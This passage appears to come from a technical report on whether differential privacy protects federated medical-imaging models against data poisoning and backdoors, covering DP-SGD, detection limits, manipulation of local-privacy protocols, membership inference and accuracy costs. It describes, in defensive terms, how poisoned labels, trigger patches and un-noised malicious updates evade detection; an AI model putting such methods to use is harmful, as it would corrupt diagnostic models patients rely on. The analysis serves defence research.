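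Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found a much larger gap. They put a small patch on images from one class of everyday photographs and labelled them as another class. When they poisoned 500 images, a tenth of the class, DP-SGD held the attack's success rate to 1% or less at ε = 2. The theorem's factor for 500 records at that budget is e^(−1000), so the theorem guaranteed practically no protection.

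They compared DP-SGD with three other methods. PATE trains 200 "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, and their votes label the images that train a final "student" model. ALIBI and LP-2ST add noise only to the labels, so they don't protect the images. The table gives the best accuracy each method reached while keeping the attack's success to 1% or less. An undefended model reached 91.2% accuracy.

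| Method | ε | Accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7 | 140 |
| PATE | no privacy guarantee | 85.0 | 220 |
| ALIBI | 2, labels only | 89.5 | 59 |
| LP-2ST | 0.9, labels only | 79.9 | 58 |

DP-SGD lost less than three percentage points, but the task was easy. Razmi and colleagues retrained only the final layers of a large network that had already been trained on clean photographs. Noise does much less damage to those layers than it would across all 10 million parameters of the pneumonia classifier.

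PATE's results suggest that the protection sometimes came from splitting the data and requiring agreement, much as in SafeNet, rather than from privacy. When half of the class was poisoned, PATE without any noise did better than all the private methods. It discarded any label on which too few teachers agreed, which removed many of the poisoned images.

The label methods are suited to defending against an attacker who relies mainly on false labels, because noise weakens the link between the trigger and the wrong answer. They would not be enough for hospitals, because radiographs are private too, not just their labels.

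Poisoning attacks can also test a privacy claim. If an attacker poisons four records and raises the chance of some outcome from 1% to 55%, then ε must be at least (ln 55)/4, or about 1, ignoring δ. If the developer claimed an ε of 0.5, there is an error in the software or the privacy accounting. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used poisoning this way to measure how private DP-SGD is in practice.

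### Clipping stops one record, noise stops many

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and adds noise, and only the noise hides who was in the data. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) varied the two separately in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They had noticed that poisoned records tend to produce gradients that are larger than those of clean records and point in a different direction, so they expected clipping to reduce the poisoned records' influence.

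Their main attacks retrained a finished model on data containing poisoned records, so that it would misclassify one chosen record. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, with the share of the model's accuracy lost to the defence in brackets.

| Data and attack | No defence | Clipping alone | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, one poisoned image | 50% | 21% (48% lost) | 21% (15% lost) |
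| Shopping records, one poisoned record | 47% | 9% (under 10% lost) | 9% (under 10% lost) |
| Shopping records, several poisoned records | 100% | about 95% or more (1% lost) | 7% (75% lost) |

Clipping works well against a single record because one short gradient can't move the model far. With several records it merely raised the number the attacker needed, from about one to about five on average. Each gradient is short, but they all point the same way and add up. Stopping this took so much noise that the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. (On the photographs, the noise let the researchers reach the same protection at a lower cost, presumably with a looser limit on the gradients.)

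Many of these settings gave no meaningful privacy. A hospital that wants only protection against a few bad records could therefore use clipping without adding noise, but it could not claim differential privacy.

The 250 marked radiographs resemble the last row of the table. Clipping looks even less promising in the researchers' measurements on a simple backdoor, a white square added to 1% of the images in a clothing dataset. The poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones at first, but the difference faded as the model learned the square. Clipping therefore mainly slows the early stage of such an attack.

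Razmi and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing the settings. More noise reduced both the backdoor's success and the model's accuracy on ordinary images. Whether a tighter limit on the gradients helped depended on how fast the model learned. With heavy noise, a tight limit and slow learning, the attack worked better than expected, perhaps because the model could hardly learn ordinary images but still learned the repeated patch.

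According to Razmi and colleagues, *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, a 2021 workshop paper by Jagielski and Oprea, argued that differential privacy is not in itself a defence and that DP-SGD's robustness may come from settings other than the noise. Hong and colleagues' results for single records and PATE's success without noise support this. Against many poisoned records, though, noise clearly gave protection that clipping could not.

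The amount of accuracy lost to the noise also depends on the attack. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes poisoned images that look normal and carry correct labels. Adding enough differential privacy noise to push that attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy by more than 20% on a standard set of small photographs.

More recent papers, such as *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) and *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), study attacks on federations that already use differential privacy. A method that stopped an older attack may not stop an attacker who has planned for the noise. None of the neural-network experiments described here used radiographs, so the hospitals would have to test their own model with their own trigger before relying on DP-SGD.

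### Protecting a whole hospital

Making the hospital the protected unit seems to solve the problem of one hospital poisoning many records, because Hospital 8 counts as one unit whether it poisons 250 images or all 5,000. At ε = 1, its participation can reduce the expected cost to no less than 0.37 times what it would be without the hospital (again leaving δ aside).

The difficulty is the amount of noise. The server clips each update to a length S, adds them up, adds noise with standard deviation σS to each parameter and divides by 20. The noise has 10 million independent components, so with σ = 1 its length in the average is about

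S × √10,000,000 / 20 ≈ 158 S

The average of the clipped updates is never longer than S, so the noise is at least 158 times as long as the signal. Random noise partly cancels from round to round, but after 100 rounds it would still have a length of about 1,580 S. The updates could add up to 100 S at most, and only if all the hospitals sent updates pointing in the same direction in every round.

Even this much noise gives very little protection. All 20 hospitals take part in every round, so random selection doesn't hide any of them, and ε reaches about 90 after 100 rounds. Lowering ε to 1 would require a noise multiplier of about 37, which would make the noise almost 6,000 times as long as the largest average update.

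The method suits phones better because there are so many of them. With σ = 1 and 10 million parameters, it takes about 3,200 participants to bring the noise in one round's average down to length S. Twenty hospitals can't recruit that many participants, but they could reduce the noise from 158 S to 5 S by training only 10,000 parameters.

Xie and colleagues tested differential privacy for whole participants with 200 simulated users and a small network that told handwritten 0s from 1s. At ε = 0.63 the model was 97% accurate, and its most confident answers were guaranteed to withstand about four corrupt participants. With that ε and their δ of 0.0029, the formula allows at most 4.5, even for a perfectly confident model. Lowering ε helped only up to a point, because the extra noise made the model less confident. The guarantee also weakened when the participants' data differed more, as hospitals'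 data do.

The researchers obtained these certificates by averaging the answers of 1,000 separately trained models. Each model uses the participants' data again, so by their own accounting the total privacy budget is 1,000 times that of a single model, or about 630. A group of hospitals that did the same would prove its model robust but lose practically all of its privacy guarantee. It could release a single model instead, but the certificate applies to the average of many models, and any one of them may be worse.

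Differential privacy serves only the second of the four aims, limiting the damage. The 250 images stay in the training set, and DP-SGD clips long gradients whether or not they come from poisoned images. Nobody receives a warning or learns which hospital sent the images, and a detector that must itself be differentially private is subject to the same bound. Even if the noise suppresses the backdoor, the insider at hospital 8 can try again with 1,000 images.

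## What differential privacy does to detection

Inspecting a differentially private model for traces of poisoned radiographs is nearly the same task as attacking it with membership inference, and the noise hinders both.

### A limit on every detector

Suppose the inspector has a test that raises an alarm for some models and not for others. Its false-alarm rate, a, is the chance of an alarm when the training data are clean. The definition of differential privacy covers any set of possible models, including the set that triggers this alarm. With δ = 0, the group bound for k records therefore gives

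P(alarm with k poisoned records) ≤ a × e^(kε)

Wasserman and Zhou (2008) proved this for a single record in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*. The limit applies to every test, including searching the model for a trigger or trying it on new radiographs, because no calculation on a private output can make it less private.

The table shows the highest possible chance of detection for a test with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

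| Poisoned records | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.0028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | no useful limit | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 40 | no useful limit | 55% | 1.1% |
| 250 | no useful limit | no useful limit | 2.0% |

At ε = 0.1, an inspector would detect ten poisoned records at most 2.7% of the time, hardly more often than the test raises a false alarm. With about 46 or more poisoned records, the bound no longer rules out near-certain detection, but it doesn't guarantee detection either, and a real inspector could still miss all 250.

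The last column uses the budget at which 250 poisoned records could at most halve the model's chance of finding pneumonia on a marked radiograph. At that budget, the inspector has at most a 2% chance of noticing the poisoned records. A guarantee strong enough to keep a few records from changing the model much also hides them from anyone who sees only the model.

DP-SGD has a positive δ, which raises the limit slightly. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) gives the limit for one record as a × e^ε + δ. The paper also replaces ε and δ with a curve that shows the lowest possible miss rate for every false-alarm rate. For many small noisy steps, this curve approaches the one for deciding from a single measurement whether a normal distribution is centred at 0 or at μ. With k changed records, the distance between the two centres becomes kμ.

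The single pair and the curve can give very different limits on detection. In the earlier training run, ε is about 0.6 and μ is roughly 0.17. With ten poisoned images and a 1% false-alarm rate, the single pair gives no useful limit, while the curve limits detection to about 26%. With 24 images, the curve's limit rises to about 95%. Even these figures assume an ideal inspector who knows all the other records and exactly which images the insider might have changed.

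### The hospital can still look at its own images

A hospital's own staff can still screen its radiographs for poisoning, because the differential privacy guarantee covers only the information that leaves the hospital.

Reporting the result to the other hospitals is different, because the report is also an output computed from patient records. If hospital 8 announces an exact number of suspicious images, the model's privacy budget doesn't cover the announcement. The hospital can add noise to the number so that the bound applies to it too, or accept the small loss of privacy from an exact report.

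Removing images can also weaken the model's privacy guarantee. Suppose a filter discards every cluster of fewer than 100 similar images. It would discard a cluster of 99, but adding one more patient's radiograph would keep all 100 in the training set. That one radiograph would change the training set by 100 images, while DP-SGD accounts for a change of only one. A filter that judges each image separately, using a fixed public model, avoids this problem.

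### Finding poisoned records by their high loss

The noise can even help someone who has the records. A model trained with DP-SGD learns common patterns well and rare ones badly, so its loss should be unusually high on poisoned records. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, turned this into a detector with three steps:

1. Train a model with DP-SGD on all the data, including any poisoned records.
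2. Compute the finished model's loss on each training record.
3. Flag the records whose loss exceeds a threshold.

The bound on detection doesn't apply here because this detector reads the records as well as the model, while the third party in the earlier example saw only the model. Du and colleagues state that the detection stage gives the records no privacy protection. A hospital would therefore have to run that stage in-house.

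They tested backdoors on MNIST, which has a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They inverted four pixels in the corner of some images and labeled each as the next digit, so a marked 3 was labeled 4. The table shows how well loss separated poisoned images from clean ones. A score of 100 means that every poisoned image had a higher loss than every clean one. Random guessing would score roughly the percentage of images that were poisoned.

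| Poisoned images | Ordinary training | Clipping alone | Clipping and noise (σ = 0.1) | Backdoor success after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73.0 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 48% |
| 1% | 27.0 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 97% |
| 5% | 14.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 98% |

After ordinary training, the score falls as the poison increases, because the model learns the backdoor and no longer gives the false labels a low probability. Clipping prevented this and kept the backdoor's success rate below 0.5%, but it reduced ordinary accuracy by one or two percentage points. Adding noise had little further effect, and a noise multiplier of 0.1 gives almost no privacy, so these results are due more to clipping than to differential privacy.

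Noise mattered more in a test without a backdoor. Du and colleagues mixed images of letters into the digits and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A noise multiplier of 10 raised the detection score from 72 to 97 when 10% of the images were letters, but lowered it from 99.9 to 90 when only 0.1% were. The best amount of noise therefore depends on how many outliers there are, which the hospital doesn't know in advance.

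Another test used computer logs from the Hadoop file system, in which 16,838 of about 570,000 sessions were abnormal. The best earlier detector missed 619 of the abnormal sessions and raised 833 false alarms. With noise, one setting missed 383 and raised 762 false alarms, while another missed 123 and raised 1,040.

The paper's theorem is too weak to explain these results, so the case for the method depends on its experiments. The theorem gives a minimum difference between the loss on outliers and the loss on normal records, with losses scaled from 0 to 1. For 100,000 records and 95% confidence, that minimum is negative unless ε is below about 0.001, even before accounting for the poisoned records.

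Those experiments are old and involve no medical images, and later research does not seem to have filled the gap. The experiments on limiting backdoors had mixed results. DP-SGD kept the model from learning the backdoor in Razmi and colleagues' experiment, but Hong and colleagues' model, trained with clipping, gradually learned the white square. Learning it would lower the loss on the poisoned images and make them harder to find.

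In the running example, the method would also find only the images with false labels, which would be about 50 of the 250 if the insider marked images at random. The other 200 are correctly labelled as healthy, and a model that hasn't learned the trigger classifies them correctly. The 50 would appear at the top of the list alongside the hospital's honest labelling mistakes.

### A rare disease also has a high loss

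A model that learns rare patterns badly will also have a high loss on genuine rare diseases. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, mentioning a study in which differential privacy reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups, and write that their detector exploits the same effect.

Suppose one hospital has 40 radiographs of an unusual pneumonia that the shared model hasn't learned to recognize. They are labelled "pneumonia", but the model classifies them as "healthy", so all 40 have a high loss. A filter that automatically deletes the 300 images with the highest loss would probably delete these as well, and the next model would be even worse at recognizing the disease.

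The insider falsely labels pneumonia images "healthy", so the hospital could check only the images labeled healthy that the model classifies as pneumonia. This would skip the unusual pneumonias, but it would still flag some correctly labeled images. In healthy infants, the thymus, a gland in the chest, can cast a shadow that resembles pneumonia. A model trained mostly on adults may misclassify these images, and the children's hospital would then have many correctly labeled images with a high loss.

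Loss is therefore better for choosing which images a radiologist should reread than for deciding which to delete. At a minute per image, rereading 300 would take five hours. The radiologist can confirm an unusual pneumonia or a normal thymus and correct a false label without the images leaving the hospital.

### Publishing noisy counts

The other hospitals can't see these images, but each hospital could regularly publish a few counts, such as the number of radiographs labelled "pneumonia". Adding or removing one image changes such a count by at most 1. To make the count ε-differentially private, the hospital adds noise from a Laplace distribution centred at zero with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 14.

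Suppose everyone knows that hospital 8 should have exactly 1,000 positive labels, and the insider has changed 250 of them to "healthy". At ε = 0.1, an alarm that goes off when the noisy count is below 961 has a false-alarm rate of 1% and practically always detects the change. At ε = 0.01, keeping that false-alarm rate means lowering the threshold to 609, and the alarm then detects the change only 12% of the time. No test with the same false-alarm rate can do better, because 12% is the most that the bound permits (1% × e^2.5). *A Statistical Threshold for Adversarial Classification in Laplace Mechanisms* (2021) derives the error rates of such tests.

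In reality, nobody knows exactly what the count should be. If 20% of patients have pneumonia, chance alone gives the number among 5,000 a standard deviation of 28. Differences between hospitals add much more: if their pneumonia rates typically differ from the average by three percentage points, that contributes a standard deviation of 150. With the noise at ε = 0.1 included, the combined standard deviation is 153. An alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would have to ignore drops smaller than about 357 images, so it would detect the missing 250 about a quarter of the time. Publishing the exact count would hardly improve that detection rate.

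The group must also choose a count that the attack would change. As with the Holmes tests, an insider can avoid detection by a count of positive labels by marking images at random or relabelling healthy images to restore the total. The number of labels that staff changed after the first diagnosis would be more useful. If hospital 8 normally has about 20 such changes a month, give or take 5, another 250 would stand out despite the noise. But that count would not include false labels entered from the start.

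Publishing many counts does not help, because they share one privacy budget. If twenty counts split a total ε of 0.1 equally, each gets 0.005, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 283, which is more than the number of poisoned images.

An attacker can also make poisoning harder to detect by spreading it over time. Suppose the hospital publishes a weekly count of label changes that covers only that week's new images, so that each image uses up the privacy budget only once. An insider who changes five labels a week stays well within the weekly noise. After 50 weeks, the insider has changed 250 labels, while the noise in the total count is about 100, so the total is suspicious but hardly proof of poisoning.

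Analysts need to account for the noise when they set an alarm threshold. *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019) warns that comparing a private test statistic with the usual thresholds can produce far too many false alarms. If chance were the only source of variation in the pneumonia count, an alarm set at a drop of 66 would have a 1% false alarm rate. With the noise added at ε = 0.01, a clean hospital would trigger that alarm more than a quarter of the time.

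More complicated tests can require more data. *The Test of Tests* (2023) gives a way to make any statistical test private, but at ε = 1 the private version needs up to five times as many records as the original to keep an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate. Hospital 8 can't collect five times as many radiographs, so its private test might be only as sensitive as an ordinary test on 1,000 images.

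Someone who controls hospital 8's computers can publish a false count. A small lie is hard to prove because everyone expects the published number to be slightly wrong.

### When every participant adds its own noise

Under local differential privacy, each participant adds noise to its own data before sending anything, so nobody has to trust a server with the original data. Google and Apple have used it to collect statistics from browsers and phones. Cheu, Smith and Ullman showed in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that the method also makes lying by participants much more effective.

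Their simplest example is randomised response. Suppose an app asks 5,000 patients whether they have had pneumonia, and 1,000 of them have. To protect the patients, the app sends the true answer with probability 55% and the opposite answer with probability 45%, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.2. On average, the server receives 550 + 1,800 = 2,350 answers of "yes", or 47%. It subtracts the 45% it would receive if nobody had had pneumonia and multiplies the remaining 2% by ten, which gives the correct 20%.

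That multiplication also magnifies lies. The table shows what happens when an attacker controls the apps of 250 healthy patients.

| What the 250 apps do | Expected "yes" answers | Estimated share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules | 2,350 | 20% |
| Use a false "yes" as the patient's answer, then randomise it | 2,375 | 25% |
| Always send "yes" | 2,487.5 | 47.5% |

Without differential privacy, 250 false "yes" answers among 5,000 would raise the estimate by five percentage points. With it, an attacker who skips the randomisation and sends the same 250 answers raises the estimate by 27.5 points. No single answer identifies the attacker, because an honest app belonging to a healthy patient also sends "yes" 45% of the time.

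The total doesn't reveal the attacker either. Cheu and colleagues prove that in any protocol of this kind where each participant sends a single message, an attacker can make one population look exactly like another. If m of n participants are corrupt, the part of the difference between the populations that comes from manipulation is proportional to m/(εn), compared with m/n if they lie about their data but follow the protocol. Stronger privacy therefore lets the attacker distort the result more. If each person reports one of d possible values instead of a yes or no, the possible distortion grows by roughly another factor of √d, which is ten for 100 diagnoses.

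Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, studied attackers who want to make particular items look popular. With 5% fake users, the attackers could push ten randomly chosen items into the estimated top 15. The researchers also found that stronger privacy made the attack more effective.

Their defences worked for some protocols but not others. In one protocol, the attack raised the estimated frequencies of the ten items by a total of 1.58, although real frequencies can't add up to more than 1. Rescaling the estimates reduced the gain to 0.46, and looking for unusual patterns in the reports identified almost all the fake users. In another protocol, the gain was still 0.43 with both defences in place. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025).

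The same weakness affects model updates. Suppose the 20 hospitals train only 10,000 parameters, limit each update to length S, and each add noise with standard deviation S to every parameter before sending it. The noise then has a length of about S × √10,000 = 100 S, so every honest message is about 100 S long. Hospital 8 can leave out the noise and send a vector of length 100 S in the direction the attacker wants. This vector would pass a check on length and move the average by 5 S. The 19 honest updates together can move it by at most 0.95 S, apart from their random noise. DP-Poison is an attack on federated learning that uses differential privacy to hide malicious updates.

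Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that participants randomise their data, for instance with software that can prove it is running unaltered. They also recommend cryptographic methods that add noise only once, to the combined result, so the server does not need to magnify individual messages.

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* measures how much damage two corrupt participants out of 20 can do to a neural network when all updates are combined by ordinary averaging. The table shows error rates for the variant in which each participant trains with DP-SGD. All three tasks have ten classes, so guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time.

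| Data | No attack | Reversed training, noise added as required | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5% | 85% | 89% |
| Pictures of clothing | 22% | 56% | 90% |
| Everyday photographs (larger network) | 37% | 61% | 90% |

In the middle column, the corrupt participants trained their models to be wrong but clipped and added noise like everyone else. The best attacks also used the number of participants to calculate which updates would outweigh the honest ones. The privacy was weak, with an ε of 13 for the first two datasets and 85 for the photographs, and the average didn't limit the size of updates, so the noise alone can't explain the damage.

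These attacks made the models useless, which any hospital would notice in testing. The experiments don't measure how well local noise would hide a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact. At a stronger privacy setting, with an ε of 0.75, one or two corrupt participants out of 20 could attack DP-SGD training very effectively, even with robust aggregation. The noise itself probably caused some of the errors at that setting.

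## What differential privacy costs in diagnostic accuracy

The noise that limits the influence of poisoned records also limits what a model can learn from genuine ones, so differential privacy reduces diagnostic accuracy to some degree. Its main benefit to hospitals is protection against membership inference, which tests until recently suggested most medical models hardly needed.

### A few patients are far more exposed than the average

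Those tests measured the attack's average success over all records. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured it for each patient separately. They used seven clinical datasets: two of chest radiographs and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye scans, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models were trained on any given patient's records and about 100 were not. They then compared the two groups' confidence in the correct label.

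For a single record, the attack's AUC (the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident than one that wasn't) is

AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of confidence among models that trained on the record, m₀ and s₀ are those of the other models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Confidence is measured on the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability a model gives the correct label. Suppose models that trained on a certain radiograph typically give the correct label a probability of 88%, a logit of about 2, while the others give it 62%, a logit of about 0.5. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is Φ(2.12), or 0.98. From one answer by one model, an attacker could tell almost for certain whether the radiograph was in the training set. A patient with several records is assigned the highest AUC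 among them, because recognising one record is enough to reveal that the patient's data was used.

On average, the attack did little better than guessing. But in every dataset a small group of patients was far more exposed than the rest, and in some datasets the attack identified a few of them almost perfectly. The models were small networks of about 1.5 million parameters. Overfitting makes such attacks easier, and the researchers had taken care to prevent it.

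Larger models exposed many more people. On the skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the small network. The share was 1 in 10,000 with a larger network of the same kind, 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer (a newer and much bigger type of network), and 1 in 10 when the transformer received more detailed images. The bigger models were also better at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues suspect that hospitals can't get better diagnosis without greater exposure, because a model has to fit unusual training records closely to do well on unusual patients.

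The researchers then looked at the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency data, these records included 126% more patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, than their share of the dataset would suggest, and 31% more Black patients. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models were trained only to judge breast density. Most of the over-represented groups made up less than a fifth of their dataset, but group size explains only part of the pattern, since the correlation was weak to moderate.

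According to the Technical University of Munich's statement *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the patient's record and a similar model for comparison. The comparison model can be easy to obtain. In one test, Knolle and colleagues used a single ready-made one to attack two published chest radiograph models and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, the records inside and outside each training set came from different hospitals, so the attack may partly have picked up differences between the hospitals' images.

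An attacker who already has a patient's radiograph may not learn much more from a membership inference attack. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, called such attacks "of very low practical relevance" and worried more about attackers who reconstruct images they have never seen. Two of the researchers, Daniel Rueckert and Georgios Kaissis, worked on both papers. How much membership in the training data reveals depends on the model, which helps reconcile the two views. If the model predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work from routine blood tests, membership reveals that the person probably has or had cancer, whereas for the 20 hospitals' pneumonia classifier it reveals little more than that the person once had a chest X-ray at one of them.

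Differential privacy reduced the risk for the exposed patients too. At ε = 1, a few of them still had a higher AUC than the guarantee seemed to allow, because it covered single records and these patients had contributed several. To bring their AUC within the limit, the hospitals would have to apply the guarantee to all of a patient's records together.

### Scores with and without privacy

DP-SGD clips the gradients and adds noise to them rather than changing the training data, and all the models in the table below scored lower with it. In TUM's statement, Kaissis understates this effect by describing differential privacy as small changes to the training data "that do not affect the model's calculations".

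The AUC here measures how well a model ranks images with a finding above those without it. Matthews correlation is 0 for random answers and 100 for perfect ones, no matter how rare the diagnosis is. The Dice score measures how much a model's outline overlaps with an expert's. All values are percentages.

| Data | Protected unit, δ | Measure | No privacy | ε about 8 | ε about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
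| 153,502 chest radiographs from Aachen | Image, 6 × 10⁻⁶ | AUC | 89.7 | 87.4 | 85.0 |
| 975 CT scans, pancreatic cancer | Patient, 0.001 | AUC | 99.7 | 99.3 | 95.6 |
| Five chest radiograph sets, model pretrained on radiographs | Image | AUC | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| Same five sets, model pretrained on photographs | Image | AUC | 84.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 |
| RadImageNet, 1.3 million scans of several kinds | Image, 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Matthews | 71.8 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
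| HAM10000, 10,000 skin photographs | Image, 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Matthews | 51.7 | 37.5 | 15.6 |
| 131 CT scans, outline of the liver | Scan, 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Dice | 91.6 | 74.7 | 42.8 |
| Same scans, outline of liver tumours | Scan, 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Dice | 28.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The first two rows come from *Private, fair and accurate* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024), which used ResNet9, a small network with 4.9 million parameters in the radiograph version. The next two are averages from *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026), which used ConvNeXt-Small, a network with 49.5 million parameters, at privacy budgets of at most 9 and 1. The rest come from Ziller and colleagues.

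An ε of 8 gives different levels of protection in different rows. The Aachen study used an ε of 7.89 per image, but its patients had an average of 4.3 images each. The simple rule of multiplying ε by the number of records gives about 34 for a typical patient. The pancreas study protected whole patients, but its δ of 0.001 is loose for a training set of 975.

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*. They found that differential privacy can leave performance largely intact in well-structured imaging tasks, but that performance often drops severely under strict privacy budgets. The 2026 radiograph paper cites a review of 74 studies, evidently this one, as finding that models remain clinically useful near ε = 10 and that accuracy falls most in small and varied groups of patients.

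The table only partly supports this. With a budget of about 8, models lost two or three points on the Aachen radiographs and RadImageNet, but 14 on the skin photographs. The model pretrained on everyday photographs lost 12 points of AUC on chest radiographs even at ε = 9. Whether a budget near 10 leaves a useful model evidently depends on the model's starting weights and the amount of training data. The pancreas scans are an exception to the rule about small datasets, probably because the task was easy. The ordinary model made almost no mistakes, and the tumour and control groups were of similar size.

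Loosening the privacy budget doesn't always recover much accuracy. With pretraining on radiographs, going from ε = 1 to ε = 9 recovered only about one of the five lost points. Clipping may explain part of the remaining loss, because it shortens gradients no matter how little noise is added. Private training also can't use batch normalisation, which mixes information from all the images in a batch, and it often omits augmentation, which adds slightly rotated or mirrored copies of images. In the Aachen study, augmentation made the private models worse. According to *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), transformers are also unstable under DP-SGD. This is a problem because they exposed the most patients in Knolle and colleagues' audit.

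### What clipping and noise do to a rare finding

In ordinary training, images the model gets wrong change it more because their gradients are longer. If an image of a rare disease produces a gradient of length 10 and a typical image produces one of length 1, the rare image counts ten times as much in that step. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 makes the two images count equally.

The noise does the most harm to findings with the fewest training images. The earlier training run had 1,000 steps, 1,000 images per step, a clipping length of 1 and a noise multiplier of 2. About 200 images in each batch show pneumonia, and one shows a rare disease that appears in 100 of the 100,000 radiographs. This example assumes that a twentieth of each clipped gradient points in the direction that would teach the model to recognize the finding.

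| | Pneumonia | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Signal per step | 200 × 0.05 = 10 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Signal after 1,000 steps | 10,000 | 50 |
| Typical noise in that direction after 1,000 steps | 63 | 63 |

The noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, because noise from different steps partly cancels. The signal for pneumonia ends up far above the noise, while the signal for the rare disease remains below it. Real gradients shrink once the model has learned a finding, so the gap between the two diseases would be narrower in practice, but the order would be the same.

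The results on liver scans fit this explanation. Tumours occupy a tiny part of each scan, and at ε = 8 the model's score for outlining them fell by almost nine tenths, while its score for outlining the liver itself fell by less than a fifth.

The Aachen radiographs fit this pattern less well. Across eight findings, the drop in AUC at ε = 7.89 was almost uncorrelated with the number of training images (r = 0.06). Congestion and fluid around the right lung each appeared in about 8 to 9% of images, but AUC fell by 3.8 points for congestion and only 1.6 for fluid. The researchers concluded that difficulty matters more than rarity, since AUC tended to fall most for findings that the model trained without differential privacy already classified poorly.

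That conclusion rests on eight findings, which is too few for the correlation with difficulty (r = 0.44) to be convincing. Even the least common of the eight appeared in almost 10,000 training images, about a hundred times as many as the rare disease in the example. The study is good evidence that a common finding doesn't lose more accuracy merely because it is less common than another, but it doesn't show what happens to a disease with 100 images.

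Medical language models probably face the same conflict. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that language models memorise rare and unique text at much higher rates than common text, and patients' notes contain a lot of rare and unique text. Noise that stops a model from repeating one patient's unusual history could also stop it from learning about that patient's condition. The losses measured for images are not a reliable estimate of how much accuracy a language model would lose.

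### Do some groups of patients lose more?

Patients from small groups have the most to gain from differential privacy, because membership inference exposes them most. They may also lose the most diagnostic accuracy if the added noise affects small groups most. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the loss does fall disproportionately on some demographic groups, though the effect varies with the data and the task. They add that most studies don't check for this disparity. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, summarizes the evidence more neutrally, saying that private training can either preserve or erode fairness.

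In the Aachen study, the model's accuracy for the smallest age group improved relative to its accuracy for the other patients. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy for each group and its accuracy for the other patients.

| Group | Share of training images | No privacy | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 2.8% | +4.0 | +7.1 |
| 30 to 59 | 27.6% | +1.3 | +1.0 |
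| 60 to 69 | 24.0% | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| 70 to 79 | 31.8% | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| 80 and over | 13.8% | −2.7 | −1.6 |
| Women | 34.4% | +0.3 | +1.4 |

The model kept more of its accuracy on young patients, even though it had seen few of them. The researchers think this is because young patients' radiographs are easier to read, since these patients hold still, breathe in properly, and have fewer other illnesses and fewer pacemakers obscuring the image. The average age in the youngest group was 21, so the result gives little indication of how the model would perform on patients at a children's hospital.

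With the pancreas scans, though, accuracy differed by age under strict privacy. At ε = 0.29, the model was 9 points more accurate for the youngest quarter of patients than for the rest, and 9.5 points less accurate for the second-oldest quarter. The pancreas dataset was less than a hundredth the size of the radiograph dataset, and its model started from scratch, whereas the radiograph model had already trained on a large American collection. The researchers found that pretraining seemed to help under-represented groups most. In the 2026 study, too, the model pretrained on radiographs did better than the other models for the lowest-scoring group.

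The choice of measure matters as well. By AUC, the same two groups of pancreas patients lost 12 and 14 points, which is hardly a difference. Accuracy depends on the threshold at which the model calls a scan positive, and the youngest quarter contained many more healthy people, so one threshold can suit one group and not another. (With about 80 test patients in each quarter, chance also plays a part.)

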